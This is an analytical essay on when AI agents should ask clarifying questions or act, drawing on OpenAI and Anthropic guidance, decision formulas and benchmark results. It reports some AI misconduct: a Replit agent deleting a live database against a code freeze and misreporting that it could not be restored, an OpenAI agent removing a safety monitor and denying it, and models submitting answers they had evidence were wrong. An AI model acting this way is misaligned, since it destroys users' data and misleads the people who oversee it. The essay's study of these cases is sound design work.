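For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advised developers to tell coding agents explicitly when to continue and when to ask for help. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask when the answer could materially change the result, and warns that it may stop when the user expects it to carry on. To counter this, OpenAI offers sample prompts. One tells the agent to "bias towards action" unless a step is clearly destructive or irreversible. Another tells it to finish all the work the user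 has already authorised before asking anything, so that the user approves a finished result. An agent building a website would complete the site and ask only before publishing it.

GPT-6 also makes corrections easier. Developers can let users send new instructions while the model is working, so a user who spots a wrong assumption doesn't have to wait until the model finishes to correct it. By default, the model also tends to ask questions without stopping work. These questions still take some of the user's attention, but they cause no delay, and if the user doesn't answer, the model can continue with its assumption.

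Anthropic leaves more of the choice to developers. Its *Prompting best practices* provides two opposite sample prompts. With one, an agent that isn't sure what the user wants infers the most useful likely action and proceeds, using tools to find missing details. With the other, it responds to ambiguity with information and recommendations, and changes files only when the user explicitly asks. Another sample lets the agent edit files and run tests freely but has it ask before deleting things or posting messages that other people will see. For payments, Anthropic recommends that the agent prepare the request and never send the money itself, even if someone says they have approved it.

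Anthropic suggests that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, have it write a plan before a large or uncertain change, and approve the plan before it edits anything. The plan shows the user the agent's assumptions while there is still nothing to undo. Because reading a plan takes time, Anthropic advises skipping it for a change the user could describe in one sentence.

Anthropic also publishes system prompts for its Claude chat apps, which are the instructions the model receives at the start of every conversation. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, in *System Prompts*, has a section on acting versus clarifying, which the programmer Simon Willison identified as new. Anthropic tells the model that when a request leaves out minor details, people typically want "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". The model should look up what it can. It should ask before trying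 only if it can't answer at all without the missing information, as when the user mentions an attachment that isn't there.

The September prompt for a newer model, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), has no such section and keeps just one sentence on the subject, which says that Claude tries to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. Perhaps the newer model needs less instruction. The November prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the same advice and tells Claude to avoid asking more than one question per response.

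That November prompt also contains an exception. If someone asks how much over-the-counter medicine to give a child and mentions neither the child's age nor weight, Claude should ask for both. The formula leads to the same conclusion. L is high because, as Anthropic notes, a small error can cause real harm to an infant or toddler, and d is low because a parent who has to ask for the dose is unlikely to notice that the number is slightly wrong.

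These prompts are only part of what Claude receives. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the index page for the collection, the company publishes one version for each current model and uses that version in some chats with web search turned off. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or for Cowork, its agent for office work. Those prompts would show more about how Anthropic wants agents to behave.

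Much of the advice from both companies tells the assistant to act on its assumptions without telling it to state them. The GPT-5 instruction told the agent to document its assumptions, but OpenAI's sample prompts for making GPT-6 more autonomous don't, and neither does Anthropic's sample prompt for acting by default or the section in the Opus 4.7 prompt. The models may state their assumptions anyway, as most of the GPT and Claude models that Song and colleagues tested tended to do. But developers who copy these prompts are relying on that tendency, and users are much less likely to correct an assumption they never learn about.

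### Mistakes that look right

The main objection to acting first is that a good agent's mistakes are plausible, so users miss them. An agent chooses the reading that best fits the request, so even when it is wrong, the result looks like what the user asked for. For example, an agent asked for a ticket to Newport might buy one to the wrong Newport, for the right day and at a believable price. As agents improve, p falls, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to see, so d could fall as well. Users may also check less carefully once they learn that the agent is usually right.

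Long pieces of work are harder still to check. In a guide for Anthropic, Shihipar describes finishing a long session with Claude Code and finding it had done more than expected. Reading the changed lines gave only "a light understanding" of what had happened, because the program's behaviour also depended on code that hadn't changed. Shihipar now has Claude write a report on the changes with a quiz at the end, and accepts the work only after getting a perfect score. That probably catches mistakes a quick read would miss, but it takes far longer than answering a question or two at the start.

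Defenders of acting first can reply that users shouldn't have to hunt for assumptions in finished work, because the agent can list them. "Destination: Newport" is accurate but useless because the user can't see what else the agent might have done, as they could from "Newport in Wales, not Essex". The order of the list also matters, since people may not read to the end. Shihipar asks for plans that start with the decisions most likely to need changing and leave routine work to the bottom. If the agent has to depart from the plan while working, it picks the conservative option, records it under "Deviations" and keeps going.

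Software can also check a written assumption. If the agent records that the meeting is in Newport, Wales, a second program can compare that with the client's address on an old invoice and alert the user only if the two conflict, so the user doesn't have to spot the mistake. This works only for assumptions that can be compared with an existing record, so it would catch the wrong Newport more easily than the wrong tone in a letter.

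But an agent can list only the assumptions it knows it made. The agent that left the default dates in place wouldn't have listed them. Software can get around this by building the list from the action itself, so that the user sees every field in the booking, including those the agent never considered. The list then gets longer, though, which makes a wrong entry harder to find, and reading it takes time on every booking, just as a question does. In the Newport example, acting beats asking by only 0.4 minutes (24 seconds) even if the user notices every mistake, so a user who needs longer than that to check the list would have been better off with the question.

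## The case for asking before costly or irreversible actions

Acting first works only if the user can correct a mistake. If the railway won't exchange or refund the Newport ticket, spotting "Wales" in the confirmation email right away doesn't help. Acting then loses the full 20 minutes on average, compared with 2 for asking. When the user could exchange the ticket in 8 minutes, acting lost an average of as little as 1.6 minutes.

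On the third view, reversibility should decide when the agent asks. An agent should proceed without asking when a step takes little time or money and is easy to undo, such as searching, drafting, or editing a file that has saved versions. It should ask before it deletes, pays, publishes or sends anything, even if it is confident about what the user wants.

Reversibility also matters in the first view, because L, the loss from a mistake, is larger when nobody can fix it. But the first view multiplies L by the agent's own estimate of its chance of being wrong, and supporters of the third view distrust that estimate.

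### When the agent is too confident

Suppose an agent buys 100 non-refundable tickets and estimates a 1% chance of a mistake each time. It calculates that buying without asking loses 1 minute on average and asking loses 2, so it never asks. The estimate is right for 90 of the tickets, but the true chance of a mistake is 20% for each of the other 10.

| How the agent decides | Questions asked | Average total loss |
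|---|---|---|
| formula, using its own estimates | 0 | 290 min |
| always asks before buying | 100 | 200 min |
| formula, using correct estimates | 10 | 110 min |

Always asking before a purchase is wasteful compared with good judgment, but it is better than judgment that is occasionally far too confident. In this example, always asking does better once more than about 5% of the agent's estimates are far too confident. The agent can follow this rule without estimating probabilities, since it only has to recognise that it is about to buy something.

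The rule also gives some protection against possibilities the agent never considered. An agent that has left an app's default travel dates in place still has to ask for approval before paying, and the user can catch the mistake if the request shows the dates.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about rules in general in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants from the model. The document mostly favours good judgment over fixed rules, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. It makes an exception where errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical, or where individual judgment may not be reliable enough. An agent with access to someone's bank account arguably meets both conditions.

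Taken literally, the rule would have an agent ask before sending a thank-you note, which is irreversible but does little harm. The rule therefore needs a minimum potential loss below which the agent doesn't ask. A designer could set this minimum by capping how confident any agent is assumed to be. If the designer always assumes at least a 5% chance that the agent is wrong, a 2-minute question is worth asking before any irreversible action that could waste more than 40 minutes. On this approach, the third view is the first view with a cap on confidence, and the two sides disagree about how low the cap should be.

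### Why waiting is worth more when a choice is final

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) explains why a decision-maker should be especially reluctant to make an irreversible choice. Its example is whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how much people will come to value it undeveloped. Planners who wait can still build later, but once they build they can't restore the land, so anything they learn afterwards comes too late. Arrow and Fisher call the benefit of waiting for more information quasi-option value, and it exists even for planners who don't mind risk.

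Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently reached the same conclusion. Henry showed that planners who treat each uncertain benefit as if it were certain to equal its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

The same reasoning applies to the Newport ticket. Suppose the client will email the address this afternoon, and waiting for it loses the equivalent of 3 minutes because fares are rising. If the ticket is non-refundable, buying now loses 20 minutes on average, so waiting is better. An agent that ignored the coming email would expect to face the same gamble in the afternoon, for a total loss of 23 minutes, and would wrongly buy now. The email's quasi-option value is the difference between 23 and 3, or 20 minutes.

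Information is worth waiting for when acting first would make it useless. But if the user can exchange the ticket in 8 minutes, the agent should buy it now, because the email will still reveal any mistake in time to fix it. Buying now loses 1.6 minutes on average, while waiting loses 3.

Not acting can also be irreversible. If the last seat on the train sells while the agent waits, the user loses that option for good. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports whichever choice keeps more options open, and an agent can't assume that this choice is always to wait.

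### When nobody is there to answer

Asking has a much larger downside when the user is asleep. Suppose the agent reaches the Newport booking at midnight, and the fare will rise by morning by the equivalent of 30 minutes of the user's time. Asking then loses 32 minutes, including 2 for the question itself, while buying a non-refundable ticket on a guess loses 20 on average. Under the formula, the agent should buy the ticket, but under the third view it should wait. Waiting is the worse choice if the estimated 20% chance of a mistake is right, but the better one if the true chance is above 32%.

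The agent may be able to avoid this choice by paying for an option it can reverse. Suppose an exchangeable ticket is available tonight for an extra amount worth 5 minutes. The agent buys the Wales ticket and leaves a message asking whether the user meant Essex. On average, this loses the equivalent of 8.6 minutes: 5 for the higher fare, 2 for the question and 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 for exchanges. Other tasks have similar substitutes, many of them free, such as archiving a file instead of deleting it or saving an email as a draft instead of sending it.

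Another remedy is to finish the reversible part first. An agent clearing out a shared folder can find the duplicates, check which files other people have opened recently and list the files to delete before deleting anything. If it also asks its question as soon as the need arises, it can do the work that doesn't depend on the answer while it waits. If that work lasts all night, an eight-hour wait for a reply causes no delay, and the only time lost is what the user spends answering.

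The user can also settle some questions before leaving, by setting a spending limit or naming folders that the agent may not touch.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has become more specific about asking since it first appeared in May 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* reproduces the original list of default behaviours, which included "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". OpenAI announced a revision in February 2025 in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records the new heading as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". This wording puts stated assumptions before questions, which is closer to the second view.

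OpenAI made this instruction a guideline, the weakest of its five levels of authority, so the context of a conversation could override it. It was much stricter about the side effects of actions, which include spending money, sending emails and deleting files. The October 2025 version put the section on controlling side effects at root level, which no user or developer can override (OpenAI, 2025).

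That version gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, OpenAI tells the assistant to work out which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask about those as appropriate. When the assistant is acting as an agent and the user's goals are unclear, it should minimise "expected irreversible costs". The word "expected" means the assistant must still consider probabilities, so OpenAI combines the first view with the third.

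OpenAI's other examples mostly involve making actions easier to undo. When a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails, OpenAI recommends that the assistant offer to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. OpenAI also recommends backups and dry runs, which test an action without carrying it out. It prefers actions that the assistant can reverse itself to ones that the user would have to reverse.

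For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the user and the assistant to first agree on a scope that covers what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March and tells the assistant to book everything. Before booking, the assistant lists its plan, in which it assumes the user prefers non-stop flights and sets a $4,000 budget that the user never mentioned. The user can correct all of this in one reply before any money is spent. The scope must also have a time limit, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new scope.

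OpenAI revised the Spec again on 29 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the new version, the Spec's section on memory and context tells the model to disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action is expensive. This rules out silent assumptions in those cases, but seems to let the model choose between disclosing and asking. For a non-refundable purchase, the third view would accept a stated assumption only if the user saw it before the agent paid.

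In one of the new examples, an agent that pays the user's bills automatically should ask before paying one whose bank details have changed. The user has already approved routine payments, so asking about each one would achieve little, but changed details may be a sign of fraud. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the new version with the previous one, describes another example. A user who once asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI counts both placing the order and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether the user means to make an exception or would like to wait a little before deciding.

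The revision also moved the section on side effects from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. By default, the model still needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user well beyond what the request implies. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) regretted the change but noted that Claude Opus thought it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model how to handle hard cases. This seems fair of the example with changed bank details, since an unusually large bill from a familiar supplier would be a harder test.

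### Anthropic's constitution

In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues want Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of a request and to ask in cases of "genuine ambiguity". They list asking more than necessary on simple agentic tasks among the faults that make Claude annoying and less useful. They also say that Claude shouldn't take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked to, so a user's confirmation isn't enough for the most dangerous actions.

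The constitution also says that Claude should ideally raise concerns before starting a task, because a half-finished action can do more harm than either finishing or never beginning. It compares this to a surgeon, who should decline an operation they have doubts about rather than stop halfway through. A rule that has an agent pause just before an irreversible step can therefore make it ask too late. Suppose an agent is moving a traveller to a different train. If it cancels the old ticket before asking which new train they want, the traveller has no ticket while the agent waits for an answer, and the new train may fill up. The agent should ask before cancelling, even though the question is about the purchase.

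### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was using the agent to build an app. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to *AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025, *Fortune*). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change, and had told the agent not to go ahead without permission.

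A question would have prevented the deletion if Lemkin had seen it and said no, as he presumably would have. But the request wasn't underspecified, because Lemkin had already told the agent to ask. It ran the command anyway, so the incident is better evidence that the agent ignored an instruction than that it misjudged when to clarify. Another instruction to ask before deletions might not have changed anything.

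The Replit incident supports a rule based on actions, as long as something other than the model enforces it. Software can recognise a command to delete a database and block it until the user approves, but it can't easily tell whether the model has understood the user. Software can also keep the agent away from live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating the databases that agents work on from those that running apps use.

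Such controls are still needed. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A week before the October revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### Approval fatigue

People who get too many requests for approval may start to approve them without reading, a problem called approval fatigue. This is the most serious practical problem for the third view, because a question protects users only if they think about their answer. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything automatically.

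The formula can include the user's attention. Let a be the probability that the user catches a mistake when the agent asks for approval. Then

Average loss from asking = c + p × (1 − a) × L

For the non-refundable ticket, asking loses an average of 2 + 20 × (1 − a) minutes, where a is the share of mistakes the user catches. If the user catches every mistake, asking loses only the 2 minutes the question takes. If they catch half, it loses 12 minutes, which is less than the 20 lost by acting without asking. If they approve everything unread, it loses 22, because the question prevents no mistakes. Asking is worthwhile here if the user catches more than one mistake in ten.

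Users probably catch a smaller share of mistakes as the number of requests rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that a user catches 90% of mistakes when the agent asks once a day and 20% when it asks twenty times a day. If only one of the twenty requests is about a non-refundable ticket, the average time lost to missed mistakes on that ticket rises from 2 minutes to 16. The other 19 requests therefore add 14 minutes to the expected loss, on top of the time spent answering them. Any calculation that assigns the same fixed amount of lost time to every question will miss this effect.

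An assistant should save approval requests for costly or irreversible actions. An agreed spending limit removes the need to ask about small purchases, and archiving items instead of deleting them removes the need to ask about deletions. Phrasing the request as a choice can also help. A tired user can say yes to "Shall I buy the ticket?" without thinking, but has to choose when asked "Newport in Wales or Newport in Essex?"

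### Actions that only look reversible

It isn't always obvious whether an agent can undo an action. An agent can restore a deleted file from a recent backup, unless the backup turns out to be empty. It can take down a web page a minute after publishing it, but people may already have read it. Editing a file is usually safe, but in some software projects, saving a change to the main copy automatically publishes it to customers. A ticket may be refundable only until midnight.

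Agents can misjudge reversibility in either direction. After the deletion, Replit's agent told Lemkin that the database could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and it worked, as Sharwood (2025) reported for *The Register* in *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data for good. The opposite mistake, treating a permanent action as reversible, leads the agent to go ahead without asking, which defeats the purpose of the rule.

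The third view still relies partly on unreliable judgment, but the judgment is easier because reversibility depends mostly on the tool, not on what a particular user meant. A developer can work out once that a command permanently deletes files and mark it as requiring approval, but nobody can work out in advance which Newport every user will mean. When the agent doesn't know whether an action is reversible, it can treat the action as irreversible until it has made a backup and checked that the backup works.

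### Small mistakes that add up

A rule applied to one action at a time can allow small losses that add up to a large one. Suppose an agent is renaming 200 invoices by date and has to guess whether 03/04 means 3 April or 4 March. Correcting one name takes half a minute, so under the rule the agent guesses instead of asking. But it makes the same guess for every invoice. If the guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, the average loss is 0.3 × 200 × 0.5 = 30 minutes, which a 2-minute question would have avoided.

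Spending can add up in the same way, since fifty purchases of $4 each stay under a limit of $5 per purchase but cost $200 in total. This is easy to fix because the scope OpenAI recommends can include a maximum cost for the whole task, which software can enforce. For the invoices, the agent could record the old names so that one command restores them all.

The rule works less well when steps build on each other. The way a program stores customer records is easy to change on the first day, but not after a week of work that depends on it. No single step was irreversible, so the rule never required the agent to ask. A stricter rule could require it to ask about any assumption that a lot of later work will depend on. But a large project contains far too many of these assumptions for the user to review, so the agent would have to pick out the ones most likely to be wrong, which would require the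 same estimates of its own confidence that the third view was meant to avoid.

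## Whether current models ask too little

On all three views, an agent should ask at least some of the time, and researchers who test agents often conclude that current models ask too little. An agent that rarely asks may be guessing well, so a low number of questions doesn't prove that it asks too little. To test the claim, researchers need tasks where they know exactly what information is missing. Ideally they also have matching tasks where nothing is missing, so that they can count needless questions as well as missed gaps.

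Tests of this kind mostly support the claim that current models ask too little. They also show that many of the questions models do ask are poorly chosen, which is the bigger problem for some models. It is much less clear how much either problem harms ordinary users.

### Gaps that appear during the work

The most demanding test is *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI. It uses 150 programming tasks and 150 database queries from existing benchmarks. Domain experts planted gaps in each task, usually three to five, for a total of 1,131. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary detail is missing, as when a query calls for "quick pit stops" without defining how quick. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request about countries in the Middle East, a region that different users would define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions.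 One query calls for statistics about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

An agent can discover most of these gaps only after it starts work. For example, it can't know that a database has seven similar rating columns until it looks. To check this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text of the database tasks and let it ask questions, but didn't give it access to the databases. It found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. Asking questions before starting work helped the phone agents that Ning and colleagues tested, but it would achieve little here.

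The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses a language model to compare each question with the list of planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the prepared answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". It rejects questions that are too broad, and it answers only one part of a question that covers two gaps. A helpful colleague would probably answer both parts, so the tool makes agents look a little worse at asking than they are.

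Trinh and colleagues combine the precision and recall of an agent's questions into a single score, which they call Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This average is high only if both numbers are high, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

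Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a value-of-information calculation does not. If each question takes 2 minutes and each unresolved gap wastes 100 minutes, those 50 questions take 100 minutes and save 400. Few users would put up with that many questions, but on those figures the agent was right to ask. Ask-F1 is good for comparing models, but designers can't use it to decide how many questions an agent should ask.

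### Too few questions or the wrong ones

The researchers first tested four models on the tasks with no details missing, then with details missing and the tool for asking available. Each model had three attempts at a task and passed if any succeeded.

| Tasks | Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
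| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 1.0 | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 1.7 | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 6.6 | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 4.5 | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Programming | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 1.5 | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| Programming | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 1.8 | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
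| Programming | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 2.7 | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 4.7 | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |

All four models did far worse when they had to ask, but for different reasons. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked too little. Its questions were as precise as Claude Opus 4.6's (54.3% for both), but Claude found far more gaps because it asked 4.5 questions per task and GPT-5.4 asked 1.7. These tasks have about four gaps each and a question can resolve only one, so GPT-5.4 could not have found more than about 43% of the gaps even if every question had found one.

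On the programming tasks, Claude asked 4.7 questions per task, more than enough to cover an average of 3.6 gaps. But only about a quarter of its questions addressed a gap, and it found barely a third of the gaps. More questions of the same quality would have helped somewhat, but its main problem was asking about the wrong things. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same problem on the database tasks, where it asked the most questions of any model and nearly two-thirds of them didn't address a gap.

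The pass rates make the problem look worse than the recall figures do, because an agent has to resolve every gap in a task to pass. An agent with an independent 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in 41% of attempts.

Trinh and colleagues also report results for later models. Across both kinds of task, GPT-5.5 found 53% of the gaps, compared with 25% for GPT-5.4, and its precision stayed at 53%. It passed 32% of the programming tasks, up from 1% for GPT-5.4. Claude improved less. Opus 4.7 passed 27% of all tasks and Opus 4.6 passed 24%, with almost the same recall and slightly lower precision.

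The jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 suggests that a model family's way of failing can change a good deal in one release, although the researchers describe it as a stable fingerprint, "baked in by training". Their own training experiment, in which a smaller model learned to ask better questions, also suggests that it can change.

### Noticing a gap and acting on it

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs by why the agent failed. The two GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs, which accounted for 76% to 88% of their reasoning failures on database tasks. For example, when asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. Letting these models ask questions made little difference because they seldom identified anything to ask about.

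Claude Opus 4.6 was more likely to notice that it was stuck. It was the only model that ever wrote that a task was infeasible, but it then submitted an answer anyway. When Claude had no tool for asking questions, it pursued the wrong goal or made something up in 20 database runs, and in 9 of those (45%) it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong. With the tool, the figure was 8 out of 20. So Claude does seem to submit answers despite evidence that they are wrong, but there is little evidence of how often it does this.

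Gemini 3.1 Pro changed most when it was given a tool for asking questions. Without the tool, 56% of its failures in using the database came from never taking the critical step, such as running the query. With the tool, this fell to 18%, but most of the remaining failures were incorrect queries. The model had become more likely to act but not much more accurate. On the programming tasks, the tool did not have the same effect on how often it acted.

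### Newer models on web tasks

*PersonaCUABench* includes more recent models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the gaps in its requests are less artificial. For each of 74 web tasks with known requirements, four simulated users with different backgrounds put the request in their own words. Details were missing because the user didn't think to mention them or didn't care about them, not because an expert had removed them. The agents could ask up to five questions.

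About half the tasks were requests for information, such as comparing products. The rest required an action on a copy of a real website, such as ordering food or sending an email. On the information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. None of the other seven models asked in more than 5%. On the action tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each asked in about half of runs, while Grok 4.6 asked in under 3%.

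The agents asked least on the information tasks, where users left out more. This is roughly what the third view recommends, since the hard-to-undo steps were in the action tasks, even though it looks like under-asking.

Only 24% of the agents' questions were about something the user had left out. GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions, 158, but only 15% of them were about an omission, compared with 42% of the 65 questions DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked. Both models therefore asked about 25 useful questions, although GPT-6 Astra interrupted its users more than twice as often.

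The researchers reran GPT-6 Astra and required it to ask at least one question before acting, which did not improve its results. The share of requirements it met on the reworded requests did not clearly change, going from 43.4% to 42.1%. On action tasks with the original, complete request, the share fell from 58.3% to 47.2%.

The simulated users partly explain this result, because in the main experiment 78% of their answers added details that weren't in the task and 9% contradicted it. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. In all four runs the simulated user said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and every run failed. Real people can also give wrong answers, but the details they add are usually part of what they want. The experiment is good evidence that a blanket instruction to ask doesn't make an agent better at targeting its questions, but weak evidence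 about how much real users' answers would help.

The benchmark also gives some idea of how much harm agents do by not asking questions. In 1,230 runs, an agent scored lower on a user's version of a request than on the original. In 17.1% of these, it lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned. In 59.9%, it attempted something the user did mention and got it wrong, so asking about omissions could not have fully fixed those runs. The split is approximate because it depends on a language model's judgment of what each user had mentioned, and human annotators' agreement with that judgment was not far above chance.

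Some omissions did no harm. One original task named three businesses, but the simulated user asked only for a nearby gym. Kimi K3 found a different gym without asking. The user was satisfied, but the benchmark marked every requirement as failed.

### How much depends on the prompt

Every task in HiL-Bench has gaps, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model asks when nothing is missing. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) includes two versions of each task, one complete and one ambiguous. In each of its 112 data science tasks, an agent builds a model that predicts some quantity from a table of data. The ambiguous version leaves unclear which column to predict in 51 tasks and omits how the predictions will be scored in the other 61.

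One task is to forecast demand for rental bikes. In the ambiguous version, the researchers renamed the column of rental totals "val_1", added a plausible fake column called "val_2", and told the agent to predict the "value". Gemini 3 Flash treated the two columns as rentals by casual and registered customers and predicted their sum, which was neither of the two candidates.

Before starting, an agent could ask one question or write "NONE". The researchers tried two prompts. The permissive one just offered this choice. The conservative one told the agent to ask only if it couldn't solve the task from the prompt and the data, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. For three of the five models, the table gives the share of tasks on which each asked a question.

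| Model | What the ambiguous version lacks | Permissive, ambiguous | Permissive, complete | Conservative, ambiguous | Conservative, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | column | 100% | 100% | 67% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | scoring | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | column | 94% | 65% | 33% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | scoring | 100% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | column | 98% | 51% | 94% | 0% |
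| Gemini 3.1 Pro | scoring | 100% | 33% | 70% | 0% |

With the permissive prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question every time, even when nothing was missing. On the complete versions of the column tasks, 88% of its questions were about style. Gemini 3 Flash, which isn't in the table, mostly asked for things the answerer wasn't allowed to give, such as advice on how to build the model. It is hard to say that these models ask too little in general, because most of them asked too much when simply offered the chance to ask one question.

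The conservative prompt eliminated most of the needless questions, but also many useful ones. GPT-5.4 never asked how its predictions would be scored. The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible. An agent can submit valid predictions without knowing the scoring rule, so a model told to ask only when it can't solve the task could reasonably carry on without asking.

Stoisser and colleagues conclude that agents cannot reliably tell when to ask. That conclusion seems too strong for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the conservative prompt, it asked about 94% of the tasks with an unclear column, 70% of those with unclear scoring, and none of the complete tasks. The conclusion fits the other four models better.

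The researchers also ran the ambiguous tasks without giving the models a way to ask questions. The models chose the wrong column in 39% to 63% of runs, and no model invited the user to correct its choice in more than 4% of its final answers. Some models had noticed that the choice of column was ambiguous. Gemini 3 Flash noted this in its reasoning or code in 64% of its runs, but never invited the user to change the column.

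Some of these choices were visible to the user, though. In 75% of its runs, Gemini 3 Flash named the column it had picked in its final answer, so an attentive user could have objected. This states the assumption, but poorly, because it doesn't mention the alternative. Even this was rare on the scoring tasks, where GPT-5.4 named its choice in 18% of runs and the other four models never did.

Older models were just as sensitive to prompts. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to remove the details from 500 reports of software problems. They gave agents either the full or the shortened report. The accompanying prompt was neutral, or it encouraged questions moderately or strongly.

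| Model | Encouragement | Shortened reports with no question | Full reports with a needless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | neutral | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | moderate | 9% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | neutral | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | strong | 18% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | neutral | 31% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | strong | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | strong | 6% | 93% |
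| Qwen 3 Coder | any | 100% | 0% |

Encouraging Claude Sonnet 3.5 to ask questions made it miss fewer gaps but ask more needless ones, which is the usual trade-off. Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts when encouraged, so it must have become better at telling reports with gaps from those without. DeepSeek-v2 asked less when the prompt stressed that asking was critical, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. A developer can't assume a prompt that works for one model will work for another.

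These figures count only questions that an agent asked in its first three turns, because agents that didn't ask early rarely did so later. This slightly disadvantages agents that read the code before deciding what to ask, and reading first seems to help. When the researchers required questions, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code and then asked about four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, usually straight away, including some whose answers were in the code, and learned only slightly more than Claude did.

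### Why these tests overstate the cost of guessing

Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models that couldn't ask questions passed it at most 5% of the time. They also excluded missing details with an obvious default, such as trying a failed connection three times, because an experienced programmer would guess it. These rules make sense in a test of asking, since otherwise a lucky guess would score as well as a well-chosen question. But they remove the cases where guessing works, which may be most of the missing details in ordinary requests.

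Suppose an agent finds 1,000 gaps in its instructions during ordinary work and guesses correctly in 950 of them. Each question takes the user 2 minutes to answer, and each wrong guess wastes 20 minutes.

| Gaps | Guess every time | Ask every time |
|---|---|---|
| all 1,000 | 1,000 min | 2,000 min |
| only the 50 it guesses wrong | 1,000 min | 100 min |

Suppose an agent guesses what the user wants in 1,000 tasks, is 95% sure of each guess, and is wrong in 50. If it can't tell which guesses will be wrong, guessing every time is better for its users than asking every time. A benchmark built from the 50 failures would give that policy a score of zero and make the agent look very overconfident, even though its confidence matched its accuracy across all 1,000 tasks.

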